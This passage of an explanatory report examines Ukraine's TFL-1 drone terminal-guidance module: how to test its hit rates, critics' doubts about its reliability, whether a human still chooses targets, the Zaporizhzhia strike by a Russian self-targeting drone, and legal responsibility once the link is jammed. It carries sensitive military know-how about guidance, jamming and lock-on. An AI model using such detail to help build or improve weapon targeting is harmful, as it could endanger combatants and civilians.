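Cost per hit also depends on the mission. It may look poor if commanders save TFL-1 drones for heavily jammed targets, even when the module is doing what they bought it for. For some missions, an FPV drone may be the wrong weapon at any hit rate. Jajcay put the materials for one sortie at about $500 and a mortar shell at under $100, and most of the team's targets were within mortar range. Small Wars Journal (2026), in an article on why the US Marine Corps had chosen much more expensive strike drones, argued more broadly that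 price is only one of the things a buyer has to weigh.

### What would a fair comparison record?

The simplest fair test would have each pilot fly the same model of drone, with the module switched on for some launches and off for others. The crew would choose each target before a random draw decided whether the module would be on. Otherwise pilots might save the module for hard targets, or for easy ones, and bias the results.

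To measure the effect on hit rates, someone would need to record every mission from the request onwards: whether the drone took off, whether the pilot found and marked a target, how far away it was, whether the link failed before or after lock-on, and whether the drone hit and exploded. The record should have separate entries for damage to the target, jamming, weather and whether the target was moving. Where possible, a second drone should watch the impact, so that nobody has to guess the outcome if the video link is lost.

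Part of this record probably exists already, because officials must have some count of hits to award the bonus points for TFL-1 strikes. A hit rate also needs the number of launches, including those that failed.

The test could be small. About 80 launches with the module and 80 without would usually be enough to detect a rise in the hit rate from 20% to 40%, and the drones would cost about $70,000 at Vyriy's prices. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% would take nearly 400 launches of each kind, still a small fraction of the tens of thousands of modules that Ukrainian factories fit every month.

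## What do analysts and critics say about it?

Few outside analysts have written about TFL-1 itself, and comments on it come mainly from soldiers who use it and journalists who cover drones. Most published criticism is about AI-guided drones in general, and some of it is about weapons that find their own targets, which TFL-1 does not do.

### How reliable is automatic guidance?

In May 2025, two months before TFL-1's launch, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer that had spent almost two years testing drones that recognise targets on camera called the technology "raw", according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). The manufacturer said its performance on frontline drones was mediocre. Guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones that fly longer distances. With quadcopters, crews struggled to get close enough to a target, the software had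 trouble following moving targets, and FPV cameras could not recognise anything at 500 metres.

The manufacturer was describing the technology in general, but The Fourth Law announced the same distance, 500 metres, for TFL-1 that July. The company was therefore claiming a range that another experienced developer thought FPV cameras couldn't achieve. Reporters have since watched the company's guidance steer a drone to a moving car, which addresses the complaint about moving targets, at least under test conditions. The 500-metre range is less certain because the only figure from a soldier is 400 metres.

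A target lock can also fail just before impact. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3, a larger attack drone with its own automatic targeting, locked on to an armoured vehicle but swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The Lancet-3 is an older and different system, so the footage can't show how often TFL-1 makes such errors. But reliability matters more once the video link is lost, because the pilot can no longer try to correct a swerve.

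The engineer quoted in connection with the Nemesis brigade said that AI guidance in general has more difficulty recognising people on foot than vehicles. *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War*, written for AI Frontiers by someone who had spent time with drone units, says that autonomous targeting systems also struggle to tell combatants from noncombatants. With TFL-1, the pilot has to make that distinction before lock-on. The module has a narrower task, but it could still go wrong if the pilot marks one soldier and other people then move through the picture.

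Militaries are adopting AI faster than they can test it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026), a briefing for talks in Geneva that June. It argued that "the battlefield has become a testing ground" and that AI systems are hard to evaluate by the usual methods. This criticism is of military AI in general, but it partly fits TFL-1. Pilots were flying the module in combat months before its codification, and the results of its proving-ground tests haven't been published, so outsiders can't tell how it behaved when tracking failed.

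### Has the AI revolution arrived?

On 2 June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale and that promises of an immediate revolution were premature. Thirteen months later Axe described the widespread adoption of AI terminal guidance in Ukraine. Both wrote about AI drones in general, and they disagree less than it seems because they measured different things.

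The institute distinguished between software trained for one predictable task, such as following a target, and AI that selects targets, adapts to the battlefield and coordinates several drones. It did not count drones that recognise a target on camera as fully AI-enabled, because they still depend on a person to identify the target. TFL-1 belongs in that group, so fitting it to every FPV drone in Ukraine would still not amount to the revolution the institute had in mind.

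Axe counted terminal guidance as AI and looked at whether drones could still hit targets despite jamming. By that measure, a lot had changed. The institute had found that both armies were turning to fibre-optic drones while automatic guidance remained immature. According to Axe, large-scale use of AI targeting began in 2025, with FPV drones.

The institute also expected ordinary FPV drones to remain in use for some time because they were cheaper than AI drones. TFL-1 makes that price difference less important, since a unit doesn't have to buy AI drones if a module costing about $70 can add guidance to the drones it already flies.

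Axe called guided FPV drones "helpful" but thought fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones might prove "decisive". The middle-strike drones began hitting Russian supply convoys in spring 2026, in a zone stretching about 150 miles from the front. They are a different class of weapon from the short-range drones that carry TFL-1.

### Does a person still decide?

The main ethical defence of TFL-1 is that a person chooses every target. DroneXL accepted this in its July 2026 article on the Kolibri 10 Advance, noting that nobody had claimed the drone hunts on its own.

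Developers describe other Ukrainian systems in similar terms. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, call sign Jack, said existing systems had "task-level autonomy", including tracking and terminal guidance. CSIS likewise found that fully autonomous warfare remained an aspiration and that human oversight was still critical in decisions to attack.

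The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A drone with TFL-1 falls outside that definition as long as the pilot selects the target, even if the computer flies the rest of the way.

Some critics think having a person involved offers little protection. Andrew Hoskins, a University of Edinburgh professor who studies AI and war, called the idea of a "human in the loop" a "nonsensical argument" in *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an August 2026 article from UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet. He said operators are under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. An operator who overrules the AI and turns out to be right gains little.

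This objection is strongest against systems that propose targets for a person to approve. With TFL-1, the pilot finds the target, and the computer makes no recommendation for the pilot to defer to. Pilots may still trust the module too much by marking targets from farther away or in busier places than they would if they had to fly the whole approach themselves. Nobody has published evidence on whether they do.

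### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front. The victims were a teenage student and two men in their forties. Air defence commanders and the team that examined the wreckage told The New York Times that the drone had flown without a pilot, according to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026).

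The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model that Russia makes in large numbers. Its operators sent it towards the petrol station, and near the end of the flight its software selected the exact target, most likely propane tanks that it had been trained to recognise. But the drone failed to get around an apartment building, crashed into a wall and exploded near people sheltering there.

The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, who are a party to the war, but it is fairly specific. The wreckage from this and similar attacks contained small computers and no radio antennas. A missing antenna is weak evidence by itself, because a drone can fly to preset coordinates without one. The investigators also said they could read the code that specified which objects the drone should attack. A CSIS analyst who follows the Russian programme called these the first documented deaths from a Russian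 drone that selects its own targets.

| | Drone with TFL-1 | Molniya in Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the area? | The pilot | The operators, before launch |
| Who chose the object to hit? | The pilot, on live video | Onboard software |
| Radio link | Needed to find and mark a target; may fail afterwards | None |
| Last chance for a person to intervene | At lock-on, or later if the link holds | Before launch |

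The three people died because the drone hit a building on the way, not because the software mistook them for propane tanks. This kind of accident can still happen when a human chooses the target, though it is probably less likely with TFL-1, because the pilot can see the target at lock-on and the remaining flight is short.

### What if the scene changes after the link is lost?

Human control of TFL-1 is weakest between losing the link and impact. This interval can last more than 20 seconds if the link fails right after lock-on.

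The law of war requires the people who carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, they must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. A TFL-1 pilot can check the target on video before lock-on, as with an ordinary FPV drone. Once the link fails, the pilot can no longer see whether the attack should be cancelled, or cancel it.

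That alone does not make the attack unlawful. Gunners can't call back a shell, and many guided missiles fly on without further instructions. But TFL-1 follows an object, unlike an ordinary shell, which flies towards a place. Suppose a truck is driving away at 40 km/h and the drone chases it at 80 km/h from 500 metres behind. The drone needs 45 seconds to catch up, and by then the truck is half a kilometre further along the road, near people the pilot may never have seen.

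How much this matters depends on what changes:

- **A civilian walks up to a tank.** The tank is still a military target. The legal question is mainly whether the pilot should have expected civilians nearby when marking it, which is much more likely in a village than in an empty field.
- **The vehicle turns out to be the wrong one.** The mistake happened at lock-on, and losing the link removed the last chance to notice it.
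- **Soldiers try to surrender.** Attacking people who have clearly surrendered is unlawful. Soldiers in this war do encounter drones before they meet any enemy troops: CSIS quoted a Russian prisoner who had seen only drones until he surrendered. After the link fails, nobody is watching who could accept a surrender.
- **The module begins to follow something else.** The drone may then hit an object that no person chose, as the Lancet did when it struck the debris.

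No published legal analysis deals with TFL-1 specifically. The closest is *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* by Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), which discusses autonomous weapons in general. He argues that once jamming cuts a drone off from its operator, liability depends only on what people did before launch. If they gave the software a category of target rather than a particular object, it is hard to say who intended a particular death. International criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if the weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it.

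Much of this argument does not apply to TFL-1, because the pilot locks on after launch, to a particular vehicle they have seen. If that vehicle was a civilian car, investigators can ask what the pilot knew and why they marked it. The argument applies much better when the module switches to another object, which the pilot did not intend to hit.

Others hold that existing law is enough, since the people who deploy a weapon remain responsible for taking precautions beforehand and for the damage it does. According to Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026), Ukraine as a state is responsible for its forces' violations. Operators can be criminally responsible for unlawful attacks they carry out, and commanders for unlawful orders or for failing to act on violations they knew or should have known about. On this view, a pilot can't escape responsibility for a reckless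 lock-on by blaming the module.

But if the pilot took proper care and the tracker failed, there may be nobody to punish. The software's developer may have been best placed to prevent the error, but Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that the latest UN expert report on autonomous weapons assigns no responsibility to technology companies. He wants a treaty that would make them liable, and published his argument days before a November 2026 UN conference in Geneva that was due to decide whether to negotiate one.

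He also says that no one can verify what a jammed drone saw or targeted, even after the strike. That goes too far, because investigators in Zaporizhzhia recovered code from the wreckage. For a TFL-1 attack, a recording of the pilot's video could show what the pilot marked and what else was in view, but not the seconds after the link failed, which would be the ones in dispute.

It is also uncertain whether TFL-1 complies with Ukraine's own rules. UNITED24 Media reported that the Ministry of Defence prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires humans to verify targets "in the final stages of interception". TFL-1 complies if lock-on counts as the final stage, but if a person must be able to check the target until shortly before impact, an attack that loses its link early does not. The outlet also reported that Ukraine had no official policy on AI-driven autonomous weapons, so it is unclear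 how binding the rule is. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told the outlet that there was clearly a need for clarity.

### Does Level 1 lead to machines that choose targets?

DroneXL wrote in July 2026 that the difference between TFL-1 and the later "search and destroy" stage of The Fourth Law's roadmap is "the whole ethical argument about this class of weapon". Few other comments address the company's plans directly. The worry is that each step makes the next one easier, because software that recognises a tank in order to keep following it can already do part of what is needed to find one.

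Russia's tests show that the same model of drone can either select its own target or guide itself to one a person has picked. Before moving to the Molniya, Russia spent several months testing self-targeting on another drone, the V2U. On some of those flights, according to DroneXL, a person picked the target and the drone guided itself only over the last part.

Ukraine has also let drones attack without human oversight, though not drones fitted with TFL-1. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that ten AI-controlled quadcopters attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut in 2024 with no link to an operator, and that people who inspected the area afterwards found that a couple of soldiers and a truck had been hit. UNITED24 Media noted that his statements were the only evidence for those deaths. The Lieber Institute's *The Continuing Autonomous Arms Race* says Ukraine claimed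 as early as 2023 to be using drones that hit Russian targets without human oversight.

Most of the pressure for more autonomy comes from the war. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will end human targeting completely. This could happen with TFL-1 because the module helps only after the pilot has found a target. A drone that loses its link before then still fails, and the obvious remedy is to let the software search for targets. Units earn bonus points for strikes with TFL-1, which shows that the state is willing to reward greater autonomy.

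DroneXL reported that Ukraine kept people in charge of choosing targets for long-range strikes because those drones spend hours over civilian areas. That decision reflects a judgment about acceptable risk, which a government can reverse.

Ukraine's leaders have voiced alarm about military AI, though not about TFL-1 in particular. In September 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that AI could begin making decisions in the war as soon as the following year, and that the war should end before then (РБК-Україна, *Зеленський*, 2026). Days later, Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, warned that humanity was losing control of military AI and that autonomous drones were becoming hard to control (24 Канал, *Людство втрачає контроль*, 2026).

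The head of The Fourth Law's test team told NPR in October 2026 that humans select the target. This is a fair description of TFL-1, but the safeguard may not apply to the company's later products, since Azhnyuk has said openly that he wants full autonomy. That same month, the company's communications director, Maksym Savanevskyi, gave LB.ua an interview on whether anyone could stop or limit the development of military AI. According to the headline, *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), he said that stopping it is no longer possible.
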